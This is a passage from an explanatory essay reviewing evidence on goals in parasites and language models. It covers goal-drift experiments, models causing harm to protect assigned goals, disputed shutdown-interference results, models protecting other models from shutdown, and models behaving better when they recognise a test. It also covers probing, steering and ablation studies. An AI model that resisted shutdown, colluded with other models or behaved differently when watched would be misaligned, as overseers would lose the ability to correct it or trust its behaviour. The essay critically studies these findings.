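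But parasites can affect behaviour without manipulating it. *Proximate mechanism of behavioral manipulation of an orb-weaver spider host* points out that the change may be part of the host's defence, or a result of the parasite using up the host's nutrients. In *Adaptive changes in the behaviour of parasitized animals*, Poulin (1995) complained that researchers often relied on intuition when they called such changes adaptive. He wanted evidence that a change was complex and showed signs of purposive design, and he thought the case was stronger if the change had arisen independently in several lineages.

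Parasite-induced water-seeking seems to have evolved more than once. Bhattarai, Doherty and colleagues (2026) report in *Revealing the genetic mechanisms underpinning the parasite-induced water-seeking behaviour of insects* that some nematodes, which belong to a different phylum from hairworms, also drive their hosts into water.

Poulin and Thomas (1999), in *Phenotypic Variability Induced by Parasites*, noted that many reported examples rest on comparisons of naturally infected hosts. Such comparisons make it hard to tell cause from effect, because crickets that already spent more time near water might pick up more worms.

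In *Dehydration does not drive host behavioural manipulation by hairworms*, Coates, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) infected house crickets in the laboratory by feeding them snails that carried hairworm larvae. Control crickets ate snails without larvae. To find out whether the worms work by making crickets thirsty or by imitating thirst, the researchers also tested uninfected crickets that had gone 48 hours without water. Each cricket had up to ten minutes in a Y-shaped maze with metre-long arms, one of which led to water.

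Neither the infected nor the thirsty crickets showed a clear preference for the arm with water. But at the water's edge, both were more likely than their controls to interact with it (*p* = 0.04 for infection and 0.006 for thirst). Thirsty crickets were no more likely than controls to climb in, but they often held their heads in the water. Infected crickets never did this, and whenever they interacted with the water, they went all the way in. Infection changed the levels of 27 proteins in the crickets' blood and dehydration changed 17, with no overlap.

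The worm could be changing one of the cricket's targets, as the dial does, or overriding the cricket's control, as the boost button does. If the worm only increased thirst, the cricket should behave like any other thirsty cricket. Coates and colleagues suggest that the worm instead overrides the cricket's usual avoidance of entering water. The cricket's behaviour is good evidence against ordinary thirst, but it doesn't establish an override, because the worm might be changing some other target. The protein results are weaker evidence because they come from blood, not the brain.

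Nobody has established how hairworms change crickets' behaviour. *Proximate mechanism of behavioral manipulation of an orb-weaver spider host* attributes the change to Wnt-family proteins that the worms produce, which act on the cricket's nervous system. This seems too confident, because Bhattarai and colleagues describe the relevant studies as finding only a correlation.

Bhattarai and colleagues measured gene activity in the heads of earwigs infected with a nematode, using three or four animals at each of several stages. Only 6 genes differed in activity between early and late infection, but 233 differed between late infection and the worm's emergence in water. This is what we would expect if the worm did not alter the earwig's behaviour until it was ready to emerge. But the earwigs in the last group were already in water with worms coming out of them, and that alone might have changed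 their gene activity. The researchers also relied on natural infections, and they found some of their most interesting results only after relaxing their statistical thresholds.

An experimenter can't give a worm a new goal, but a worm's needs change as it matures, and earwigs mostly change their behaviour when their worms are mature. That comes close to the first test, although a mature worm is also bigger, which could also explain the change. For the third test, Coates and colleagues took exposed crickets that had not yet been in the maze, put them in water to make them release their worms, and then tested them in the maze. Only three crickets released worms, too few to show whether crickets go back to avoiding water afterwards.

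The worm does better on the fourth test, because hairworms can stop female hosts from producing eggs and effectively castrate males. But the evidence for control covers only a small part of what a cricket does. Infected crickets explored the maze and chose an arm more or less at random, as uninfected crickets did, and behaved differently only once they reached the water.

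## Testing language models with conflicting goals

A language model's assigned goal is usually a few sentences of text, so a researcher can replace it in seconds, which is impossible with a hairworm's goal. It is much harder to tell whether the model also has goals that nobody wrote down, because almost anything else in the text it receives can change its behaviour too.

A language model produces text one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. Developers call it an AI agent when they connect it to tools, so that some of its text triggers actions such as sending an email or buying a share. They usually state its goal in a *system prompt*, a block of instructions that comes before all other text. The model's *context* is all the text it has to work with, including the system prompt, messages from other people and its own earlier output.

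### The fund manager

*Goal drift* is an AI agent's departure over time from its assigned goal. To measure it in *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They used the system prompt to tell the model either to maximise the fund's profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. The model then bought and sold stocks over a series of quarters. Some stocks suited the profit goal and others the emissions goal, but none suited both.

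For 30 quarters, the model also received messages favouring the other goal, such as news of rival funds doing better and emails from dissatisfied investors. Other messages contained distracting technical questions. If the model started to drift, it received articles praising the fund's new direction. None of the messages contained an instruction to change its goal. The emails worked best when they appealed to its training to be helpful, honest and harmless, for instance by describing how higher profits would help pension funds.

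The drift score compares each run with a baseline run that had none of these messages:

$$GD=\max(0,\ \phi_b-\phi_e)$$

Here $\phi_b$ is the share of the available budget that the model put into stocks suited to its assigned goal in the baseline run, and $\phi_e$ is the share under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. Arike and colleagues averaged the scores from 20 pairs of runs. If the share rises under pressure, the score is 0 rather than negative, so chance variation pushes the average up. For example, if the share falls by 0.1 in one pair and rises by 0.1 in another, the average score is 0.05, even though pressure made no difference overall.

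Most of the real scores were far too large for this to matter. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, all four models drifted, scoring between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. A model with a score of 0.93 was putting at most 7% of its budget into stocks that suited its goal. Drift fell significantly when the prompt added that the stated goal was the model's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other.

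The messages in favour of emissions cuts differed from those in favour of profits, and Arike and colleagues accept that this may explain the difference in drift. The result therefore does not establish that these models preferred low emissions to profits.

In a harder version, the model had to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to low emissions. Even with the firmer prompt, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its purchases in 240 runs, some of which began with 64 quarters of profit-seeking, but in the hardest conditions it kept a few stocks that it should have sold.

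One possible explanation is that GPT-4o mini had come to value profit for its own sake. The researchers tested two more mundane ones. The first was that the system prompt was now far back in the text, in which case any text of the same length should have the same effect. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with one long message that repeated a single token, the drift scores were much lower, with one exception. They then restored the original messages but replaced the model's replies with random strings. The more random strings there were, the worse the models did afterwards.

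It seems a model can continue a pattern in its context without valuing what the pattern achieves, since nobody would infer that the models had acquired a goal of writing nonsense. This evidence is only suggestive, because most correlations between this effect and the original drift were not statistically significant.

Drift can also occur without a competing goal, when the agent loses track of its original one. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes a goal that is missing from the agent's later context from one that is present but no longer connected to the right object. Suppose an agent must not edit any billing files. During a long task, the software running it may drop that instruction to save space. Or the instruction may remain, but the model may fail to apply it to a file that someone identified hours earlier as part of the billing system. Repeating the instruction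 would fix the first problem but might not fix the second.

### Drift inherited from another model

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the stock-trading test with newer models. It tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B, as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with and without written reasoning before acting. The goal was profit, and the system prompt was more explicit than before. Over 30 quarters of pressure, all the newer models showed essentially no drift, while GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

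Each model had ten runs. A model that drifts in 10% of runs on average would still have about a one-in-three chance of showing no drift in all ten, so the result shows that drift is uncommon here but doesn't rule it out.

The scores are not comparable with the earlier ones, because Menon and colleagues used a different formula:

$$GD_t = 0.5-0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{system}}-B_{\text{misaligned}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

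In quarter $t$, $B_{\text{system}}$ is the money in stocks that suit the assigned goal, $B_{\text{misaligned}}$ is the money in stocks that don't, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the whole budget. A fund split 60–40 in favour of the assigned goal scores 0.4. Under the earlier formula, a model that put 60% of its budget into stocks that suited the goal, against a baseline of 80%, scored 0.2. The newer score can also return to zero if the model corrects itself, because it depends on the current state of the fund, not the sum of past decisions.

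Next, the researchers gave each of the newer models the record of a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had the model continue the run for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, generally moved the fund even further from its goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble getting the fund back in line with it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered reliably. The test used only one GPT-4o mini record, and most models' results varied a good deal from run to run.

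Some of the apparent drift may have been a misunderstanding of the instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt spelled out that it had to use its entire budget, including the stocks it already held. A less explicit prompt could reasonably be read as applying only to new money.

Another of their experiments is close to changing the robot vacuum's goal while leaving the flour and chairs in place. A model managed the fund for 15 quarters with the goal of making a profit. The researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal, as a system governed by its assigned goal should. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, though the reasoning version of Claude mostly did.

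This result doesn't show that Qwen and Claude had acquired a lasting goal of making money. They may have missed the change in the prompt, or their own record of buying profitable stocks may have outweighed it. The test also didn't fully isolate the effect of changing the goal, because the pressure messages changed which goal they favored at the same time.

### Obeying the right instruction

Developers try to train models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, in which the system prompt takes precedence over user messages. One might expect a model that respects this hierarchy to resist drift. To check, Menon and colleagues told each model to pursue profits in the system prompt, then immediately told it to pursue low emissions in a user message. They applied no other pressure.

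GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in all ten runs. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, even though it had drifted readily after inheriting a bad record. The Gemini models and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user, although they had resisted drift better than Qwen in several other tests.

The two tests probably measure different things. In the hierarchy test, two instructions contradict each other, and the model has to obey one of them. In the drift test, nobody gives a contrary order, so a model that always obeyed the latest explicit instruction could still pursue profits for 30 quarters. Taking over a drifting fund is different again, because the model has to break with the behaviour in its own context. A modest correlation would also have been hard to detect with so few models.

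The task matters too. In a simulated emergency room, the system prompt told the model to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages from staff and the deaths of patients pushed it to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept to the assigned goal. Only Qwen3-235B drifted notably after taking over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure. Many people would want the model to drift here and treat the sickest first, so low drift is not obviously good.

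These results come from an earlier generation of models, and developers have since released newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Resisting drift in one simulation is also weak evidence of how a model will behave in others. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in simulated high-stakes work.

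### Pushing from both sides

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested agents that write software. For each pair of values, such as privacy and the usefulness of data, they used four conditions. The system prompt favoured one value or the other, and the code either did or didn't contain comments arguing for the value the prompt didn't favour. They ran each condition ten times, with 12 programming tasks per run.

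When prompted to keep users' personal details in the data, GPT-5 mini complied until the code included comments with arguments for privacy, and then it broke the instruction nearly every time. When it was prompted to remove those details, comments with arguments for keeping them had almost no effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar asymmetry, but Grok Code Fast 1 broke its instructions mainly when the comments contained arguments against privacy.

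The researchers pushed models both towards privacy and against it. Pushing only towards privacy couldn't have distinguished a model that favours privacy from one that gives in to everybody. But some of their comments were orders. One was a notice of a legal requirement, effective immediately, to remove personal details. A model that obeyed it may have been deferring to what looked like a newer instruction from someone with authority. The asymmetry could count as a preference for privacy only if comments on the other side carried the same authority.

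Saebo and colleagues also tried to separate deliberate violations from mistakes. A program searched the code for broken rules, and a second language model judged whether the agent had explicitly planned to break them. In one condition without pressure, the prompt favoured convenience over security. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke the rule more often as the run went on, but the judge did not find corresponding plans to break it. The agents were probably just failing to follow the instruction, though an agent can also act on a plan it never writes down.

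### How much harm a goal is worth

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) studied how one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, acts when protecting its goal requires causing harm. They wrote 14 goals, from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths, and 18 harms, from leaking a meeting schedule to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. They paired every goal with every harm to create 252 conflicts in which the model had to either cause the harm or give up the goal.

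In the simplest version, the model answered A or B, and the researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model. In separate questions, they had it compare goals with goals and harms with harms, which gave each goal a score for importance, $G$, and each harm a score for severity, $H$. They then tested whether the scores predicted the model's choices:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{harm})}{P(\text{refusal})}\approx\alpha+\beta_G G-\beta_H H$$

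The other three terms are constants fitted to the data. The model is additive, so a more important goal raises the left-hand side by the same amount whatever the harm, but the effect on the probability depends on the starting probability. If a more important goal adds 2, a 27% chance of causing harm becomes 73%, while a 0.7% chance becomes only 4.7%.

This formula explained about 56% of the variation across conflicts that the researchers had not used to fit it. Goals alone explained 23% and harms alone 30%. Letting the effect of a goal depend on the harm added little. Replacing the assigned goal with a more important one makes harm more likely, so the goal influences what this model chooses. But the goal's importance and the harm's severity leave more than 40% of the variation unexplained.

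### Two meanings of a 10% rate

Safety tests often report a model's harmful-action rate, the share of runs in which it does something harmful. Jaipersaud and Creager split this rate into two factors. A run reaches a *resolution* if the model either causes the harm or refuses to. The harmful-action rate is the share of runs that reach a resolution multiplied by the share of those resolutions that are harmful.

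Suppose two models each cause harm in 100 out of 1,000 runs.

| | Causes harm | Refuses | No resolution | Runs resolved | Harmful share of resolved runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 900 | 0 | 100% | 10% |
| Model B | 100 | 25 | 875 | 12.5% | 80% |

Model A usually refuses. Model B seldom resolves a run by making a choice, but it usually causes harm when it does. If a more competent version resolved 80% of its runs and chose as B does, it would cause harm in 64% of all its runs. It might choose differently, though, because the runs that B couldn't resolve may differ from the ones it could. An unresolved run isn't always a failure, either, since the model may have referred the problem to someone else or found a safe alternative.

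How a model has to respond can greatly change how often it chooses harm. Jaipersaud and Creager turned 94 of their conflicts into short stories. Qwen chose harm 47.8% of the time when it described its next action in a sentence, and 73.8% of the time when it had to act by calling a tool. With tool calls, slightly fewer runs reached a resolution (86.9% instead of 91.7%), but the harmful share of those runs rose from 52.1% to 84.9%. Only asking this model what it would do would therefore underestimate how often it does harm when given the tools.

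Qwen took the harmful action less often when it had to discover the facts itself. The researchers put the same conflicts into a simulated mailbox. When the prompt stated that the harmful action was the only way to protect the goal, Qwen took it in 45.3% of runs. The rate was 25.4% when Qwen had the relevant emails open but had to infer which action would protect the goal, and 2.8% when it also had to find the emails.

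Jaipersaud and Creager attribute this last figure mostly to the 84% of runs in which Qwen had to find the emails and reached no resolution. That can't be the whole explanation, because roughly 18% of the runs that did reach one were harmful, compared with at least 45% when the prompt stated all the facts. Qwen may have been less willing to cause harm after finding the facts for itself, or the conflicts it resolved may have been ones where it was more inclined to refuse. The figures are also approximate, because the automatic labels were right in 25 of the 30 runs that an author checked by hand.

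### Forced choices between values

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They started from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic human values and chose 12 pairs that tend to conflict. For each pair they wrote three scenarios, one each for public, professional and personal life. In one scenario, where security conflicts with self-direction, a government proposes to monitor everyone's data to prevent terrorism.

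For the pressure version of each scenario, the researchers told the model that delay would cause systemic failure, forbade compromise, and demanded an immediate, binding choice. Another language model rated how strongly each answer expressed a given value, on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers measured each value relative to the model's other values, so when one rises, others have to fall. Under pressure, security scored an average of 0.58 higher than in the ordinary conflicts and hedonism 0.47 lower, and both shifts appeared in all ten models. Achievement rose in nine models, and tradition fell in nine.

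The prompt includes a threat of systemic failure, and giving more weight to security is a sensible response to a threat, so the result doesn't establish that these models generally put security first when the stakes are high. A better test would keep the deadline and the ban on compromise but make the consequence of delay harmless, such as a missed concert. Zhang and colleagues found similar shifts when they tried three strengths of pressure on one model, so the result doesn't depend on a single wording, but it could still depend on the threat.

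An observer looking for the value that models hold longest under pressure would get a different answer depending on the kind of pressure applied. When a prompt invited ten models to criticise each value, none turned against self-direction on average, while all of them criticised achievement. Under forced choices, most models raised the priority of achievement and lowered that of self-direction.

### The dispute over shutdown

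In 2025, researchers gave language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models interfered with the shutdown and kept working, which looked like self-preservation.

Other researchers pointed out that the models' instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown seemed to conflict. When they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. The models also complied when the shutdown was due only after the last problem. The first group had also tried clearer instructions, worded differently, and found that they reduced interference but didn't eliminate it.

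Moving the shutdown to the end of the task is like giving the saver her house and pension to see whether she keeps saving. A model whose strongest goal was to keep running should have resisted even after finishing its work. The result is compatible with a weak preference for survival that a clear instruction overrides, but the original experiment provides little evidence of such a preference.

People also disagree about how reassuring this is. Some take it as a sign that developers can constrain a model by telling it in plain language which instruction comes first. Others reply that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, just as the robot vacuum has a reason to protect its charge. They expect models to reason the same way in situations that nobody thought to mention in the prompt. That worry would be just as serious even if ambiguous instructions explained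 the interference in this experiment.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) says the evidence suggests that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but that most of the results for twelve of the models might be evidence against widespread resistance. It also says that the claim that future systems could cause a catastrophe by resisting shutdown is much stronger and needs its own support.

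More recent results are mixed. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts didn't stress the importance of the model's goal. A team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz found models interfering with the shutdown of other models, and said their prompts didn't stress the goal. If so, emphasis on the goal can't explain their result, but other features of the scenario might. In some cases, for example, the model had a history of friendly interactions with the one it protected.

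### Playing a part and recognising a test

Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. If a test scenario resembles one of these stories, the model may resist shutdown because it is following the story's usual plot.

Zhang and colleagues show that giving a model a role can easily change the values it expresses. They compared neutral prompts with ones that asked the model to argue in a role, such as a security official or a civil-rights activist. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the model expressed the value most strongly when arguing for it, less with the neutral prompt, and least when arguing against it. In a further test, two models told to live by a single value put it first every time, even when the value was power or hedonism. A test that tells a model to act as a ruthless fund manager may therefore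 show only that the model can play that role.

A model may also follow a choice that appears in its own transcript, whether or not it would have made that choice. Jaipersaud and Creager inserted an answer into the transcript as if Qwen had given it, then asked Qwen to act. Qwen acted harmfully about 98% of the time after an inserted choice to cause harm, and about 3% of the time after an inserted refusal. This looks similar to inherited drift, but the next instruction told Qwen to act, so the task may have seemed to require consistency with the inserted answer.

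Recognising a test can also change a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports that a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real. This suggests that good behaviour in obvious tests may be misleading. But the comparison groups runs by what the model happened to write, and some other difference between those runs could have affected both the statement and the behaviour. Randomly varying the realism of the scenario would be a better method.

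A model that knows it is being tested won't necessarily follow its assigned goal more closely. Menon and colleagues saw signs of such awareness in some transcripts, and suggest that a model might follow the user instead of the system prompt to show the testers how flexible it is.

### What a sound test must vary

Suppose a restaurant chain tells an AI agent to buy its vegetables from local farms, but the agent keeps ordering from cheaper suppliers abroad. An investigator suspects the agent has a goal of saving money. The investigator can test each rival explanation by changing something in the agent's situation.

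| Rival explanation | Change | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| It gives in to any pressure | Tell it to buy cheaply, then send equally forceful emails in favour of local farms | It buys from local farms |
| Its instructions are ambiguous | State that local farms come first even when they cost more | The cheap orders stop |
| It is copying earlier orders | Start with an empty record, or one full of local orders | It buys from local farms |
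| It is playing a role | Stop describing it as a tough negotiator | The cheap orders become rarer |
| It has recognised a test | Vary at random how realistic the suppliers look | Its orders change with the realism |
| It can't find local farms | Give it a list of them | It buys from local farms |

If the cheap orders stop, a firm instruction may have overridden a real preference for saving money. The result shows only that any such preference doesn't govern the agent's orders when the instruction is clear. If the cheap orders continue despite every change, a goal of saving money becomes more plausible, though the agent may be saving only to stay within a budget somebody else set.

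Testing every combination of the six changes would take 64 conditions, or 640 runs at ten per condition. Making one change at a time would take only seven conditions, including the original, but would miss causes that have an effect only in combination. For example, GPT-5-mini had trouble with an inherited record under the less explicit prompt but not the more explicit one.

If the restaurants will let the agent place orders and search for suppliers itself, the investigator should do the same in the test, because what the agent says it would do may be very different from what it does. The investigator should report runs in which it orders nothing separately. Even then, two agents with different goals might behave identically in every condition, and telling them apart would require evidence from inside the model, such as its activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer).

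## Looking inside a model for the goal in charge

Suppose the restaurant chain's agent aims to save money but buys from local farms whenever it expects someone to check its orders. It would pass every test it recognised, and so would an agent that follows its instructions. An investigator would like to tell the two apart before leaving either unchecked.

### Probes, steering and patching

A language model is a neural network, which turns input into output through a series of layers. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations.

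A *probe* is a classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. To test whether an agent represents a supplier as foreign, researchers would record its activations in many cases where they know whether the supplier is foreign, train the probe on some of those cases and check its accuracy on the rest.

*Steering* means adding a chosen list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model runs. The vector is often the average difference between the activations in two kinds of case, such as orders from local farms and orders from abroad. *Activation patching* means copying activations from one run into another. If activations from a run about carrots make the model order carrots in a run about leeks, the copied activations can influence what it orders.

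A probe alone can't show that a model uses the information the probe finds. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a tiny network that takes three numbers and computes the sum of the first two, the sum of all three, and a copy of the third. Its output depends only on the sum of all three. Given 2, 3 and 4, it computes 5, 9 and 4, and outputs 9. A probe could read the 5 perfectly, yet changing the 5 to 500 would leave the output at 9.

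Large models can also contain information that they fail to use. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when the model gave a wrong answer, a probe identified the correct one from about 50 candidates 73.9% of the time.

### Beliefs and plans on a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined probes with behavioural tests of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The model received a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

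The model made more wrong moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. This could mean that it pursued the goal less consistently there, or just that the task was harder. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, but adding a useless key did. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association may compete with the assigned goal.

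To see whether mistaken beliefs about the map could explain the model's wrong moves, the researchers trained a probe to reconstruct the map from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began reasoning in writing. The probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares correctly. The reconstructed maps showed little detail about walls, but they placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids.

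On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real map, 57.9% were optimal on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many errors came from poor information rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That seems too generous, because the model's moves fit the reconstructed map slightly less often than the real one, on which about 87% were optimal. With only four moves to choose from, some wrong moves would also fit an inaccurate map by chance.

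Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves. It got the first move right 66.5% of the time using activations from after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% using activations from before. But the earlier activations were better for predicting longer sequences. With them, the probe got the first five moves all correct 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The model may therefore have a rough plan before it reasons. This is weak evidence, though, because a probe that had learned only that agents tend to keep going in the same direction would also beat random guessing.

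The patching results were less encouraging. The researchers moved the agent or the goal so that a different move was correct, then copied activations between the two versions of the grid. Copying one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, some of them at the tokens where the probes had decoded the map. Copying all the layers at once did change the move, but only at the grid tokens, which is much like showing the model the other grid, or at the token just before the answer, which is much like copying the other answer. So the model contains a rough map, but nobody has shown that it uses the map the probes decoded to choose its moves.

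### The cheese and the corner

An older study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), had more success with a smaller network. Langosco and colleagues, who ran the coin experiment, had trained the network to find cheese in mazes, with the cheese always in a 5-by-5 region at the top right. When Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

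In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner divided, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so always predicting the cheese would have been right that often. A formula based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. As with the hungry mice, the goal that prevailed depended on the situation. The network was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was close to the point where the paths divided.

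The network has 128 *channels* about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high values followed the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in these 11 with ones from other mazes. This changed the network's preferred move at the dividing point in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the route mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

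Raising one of the 32,768 activations at this stage often sent the network to the matching part of the maze, even when the real cheese was elsewhere. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese worked better still. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other mechanisms for seeking cheese that they didn't find.

This edit may not have changed the network's goal, although they describe it as retargeting the network. It may have changed only where the network registered the cheese, just as holding a candle under a thermostat's sensor changes what the heater does without changing the temperature setting.

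The same doubt applies to their steering vectors. They made a "cheese vector" by taking the activations for a maze with cheese and subtracting those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made the network less likely to go for the cheese, and it often behaved much as if the cheese weren't there. Adding the vector had no effect. Adding a "top-right vector" made the network more likely to head for the top-right corner, but subtracting it did not make the network less likely to go there. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects. This suggests that the two goals depend on partly separate mechanisms, and that no single variable strengthens one by weakening the other.

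### Which instruction wins

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) describes a single direction in the activations of one layer of a language model. This direction determines whether the model answers from its prompt or from what it learned in training when the two conflict, for example when the prompt states that Paris is in England.

Conflicts between the system prompt and the user are closer to a conflict of goals. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to answer in plain prose and to answer in JSON, a data format. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of these conflicts. A probe trained on the model's activations just before it answered predicted which instruction it would follow with 97% accuracy.

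A classifier given only which instructions were in conflict and how they were phrased reached 80%, so the probe's accuracy is less impressive than it looks next to the 50% expected from guessing. A model that sometimes follows the system and sometimes the user must also differ internally between the two cases at some point, so a probe that reads the activations this late may be detecting a decision the model has already made.

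Steering is a better test of whether the signal affects the model's behavior. On four of the conflicts, Llama without steering obeyed the system prompt in 13.2% of its coherent answers. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a probe for each conflict, and steering with the average of the four raised this to 53%. Steering with the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it to only 15.6%.

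This mismatch seems to be common. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best directions for detection differed from the best directions for steering. A probe can exploit anything that varies with the concept, even if changing it wouldn't affect the model's behavior. If steering along a probe's direction has no effect, the model may still use the information in some other form.

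Successful steering can also mislead investigators. In *Who is In Charge?* (2025), steering pushed a model's answers towards a particular style regardless of whether the system prompt or the user had asked for it. An investigator who tested only cases where the system prompt asked for that style would think steering had made the model more likely to follow the system prompt. They could discover the mistake by swapping the system prompt's instruction with the user's and testing again.

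Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, changed how strongly each instruction affects a model by adjusting its *attention heads*, the parts that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Where a head gave more weight to the user's instruction, they amplified what it took from the system prompt and weakened what it took from the user. In one test, this raised Llama-3.1-70B's obedience to the system prompt from 4.9% to 92%. When a user message contained conflicting demands from people of different rank, such as a CEO and an intern, the method also cut compliance with the senior person from 42.5% to 15.9%.

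This intervention is like changing the gains of the heater and the cooler while leaving their set-points alone. It shows that the relative strength of the two instructions helps determine the answer, but not that the model has a part that ranks instructions, because amplifying one instruction could work just as well in a model without such a part.

### When removing a part changes little

Researchers also use *ablation*, which means disabling part of a model to see what it contributes. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) applied this to conflicts between a prompt and what a model had learned in training. Suppressing five attention heads made three models much less likely to follow the prompt. Suppressing five randomly chosen heads in the later layers made almost no difference, so the effect didn't come from general damage.

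An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disable the attention heads in one layer, a later layer seems to compensate. The compensation is usually incomplete. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) cites an estimate that it makes up for about 70% of the loss, so removing a part that adds 10 points to an answer's score would lower the score by only about 3.

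A part that seems to step in when another is removed may have already been opposing it in the intact model. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this happens in one much-studied task. The heater and the cooler work the same way. When both were running, the heater's output was worth 21 degrees, but unplugging it cooled the room by only 5.25 degrees. The drop was small because the cooler then had less heat to remove, not because a backup heater came on.

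### Replacing the goal

The most informative test for the robot vacuum was to change its goal and see whether its behaviour changed to match. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this inside a language model in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave a Qwen coding model lists of two to four programming tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They identified 122 attention heads whose output, just before the model started a task, carried information about which task was next.

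When the researchers copied this output into a program in another programming language, the model carried out the copied task about 87% of the time on average. It had to write different code there, so the activations probably contained more than the next few words. However, another language model judged the results and gave credit for partial solutions.

These heads also show that ablation can be misleading. The model could still do the next task when the 122 were the only heads in its upper layers with access to the task description. But when the researchers cut off the 122 and left the others alone, the model did almost as well. Performance dropped sharply only when they cut off a wider set of 250. Someone who tried only the smaller ablation might have concluded that the 122 heads were unimportant.

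The model doesn't seem to carry the goal forward from one token to the next. Sen Sharma and colleagues think it keeps rereading the task description and comparing it with the code written so far. When they made the 250 heads read a description with a different next task, the model switched to that task about 94% of the time, which supports their view. If they are right, much of the goal stays in the prompt. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) similarly warns that an agent's goal need not be entirely inside the agent, which limits what a probe can find.

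The tasks on these lists didn't conflict, so the experiment can't show how a model chooses between goals that do. Goals that nobody wrote down are even harder to study this way, because there is no description to swap. Sen Sharma and colleagues tried their method on a model that other researchers had trained to give risky financial advice. Before the model began to answer a question about an unhappy marriage, its activations seemed to show that it was about to recommend drastic action. But they present this only as an example, and their readings didn't always match what the model then wrote.

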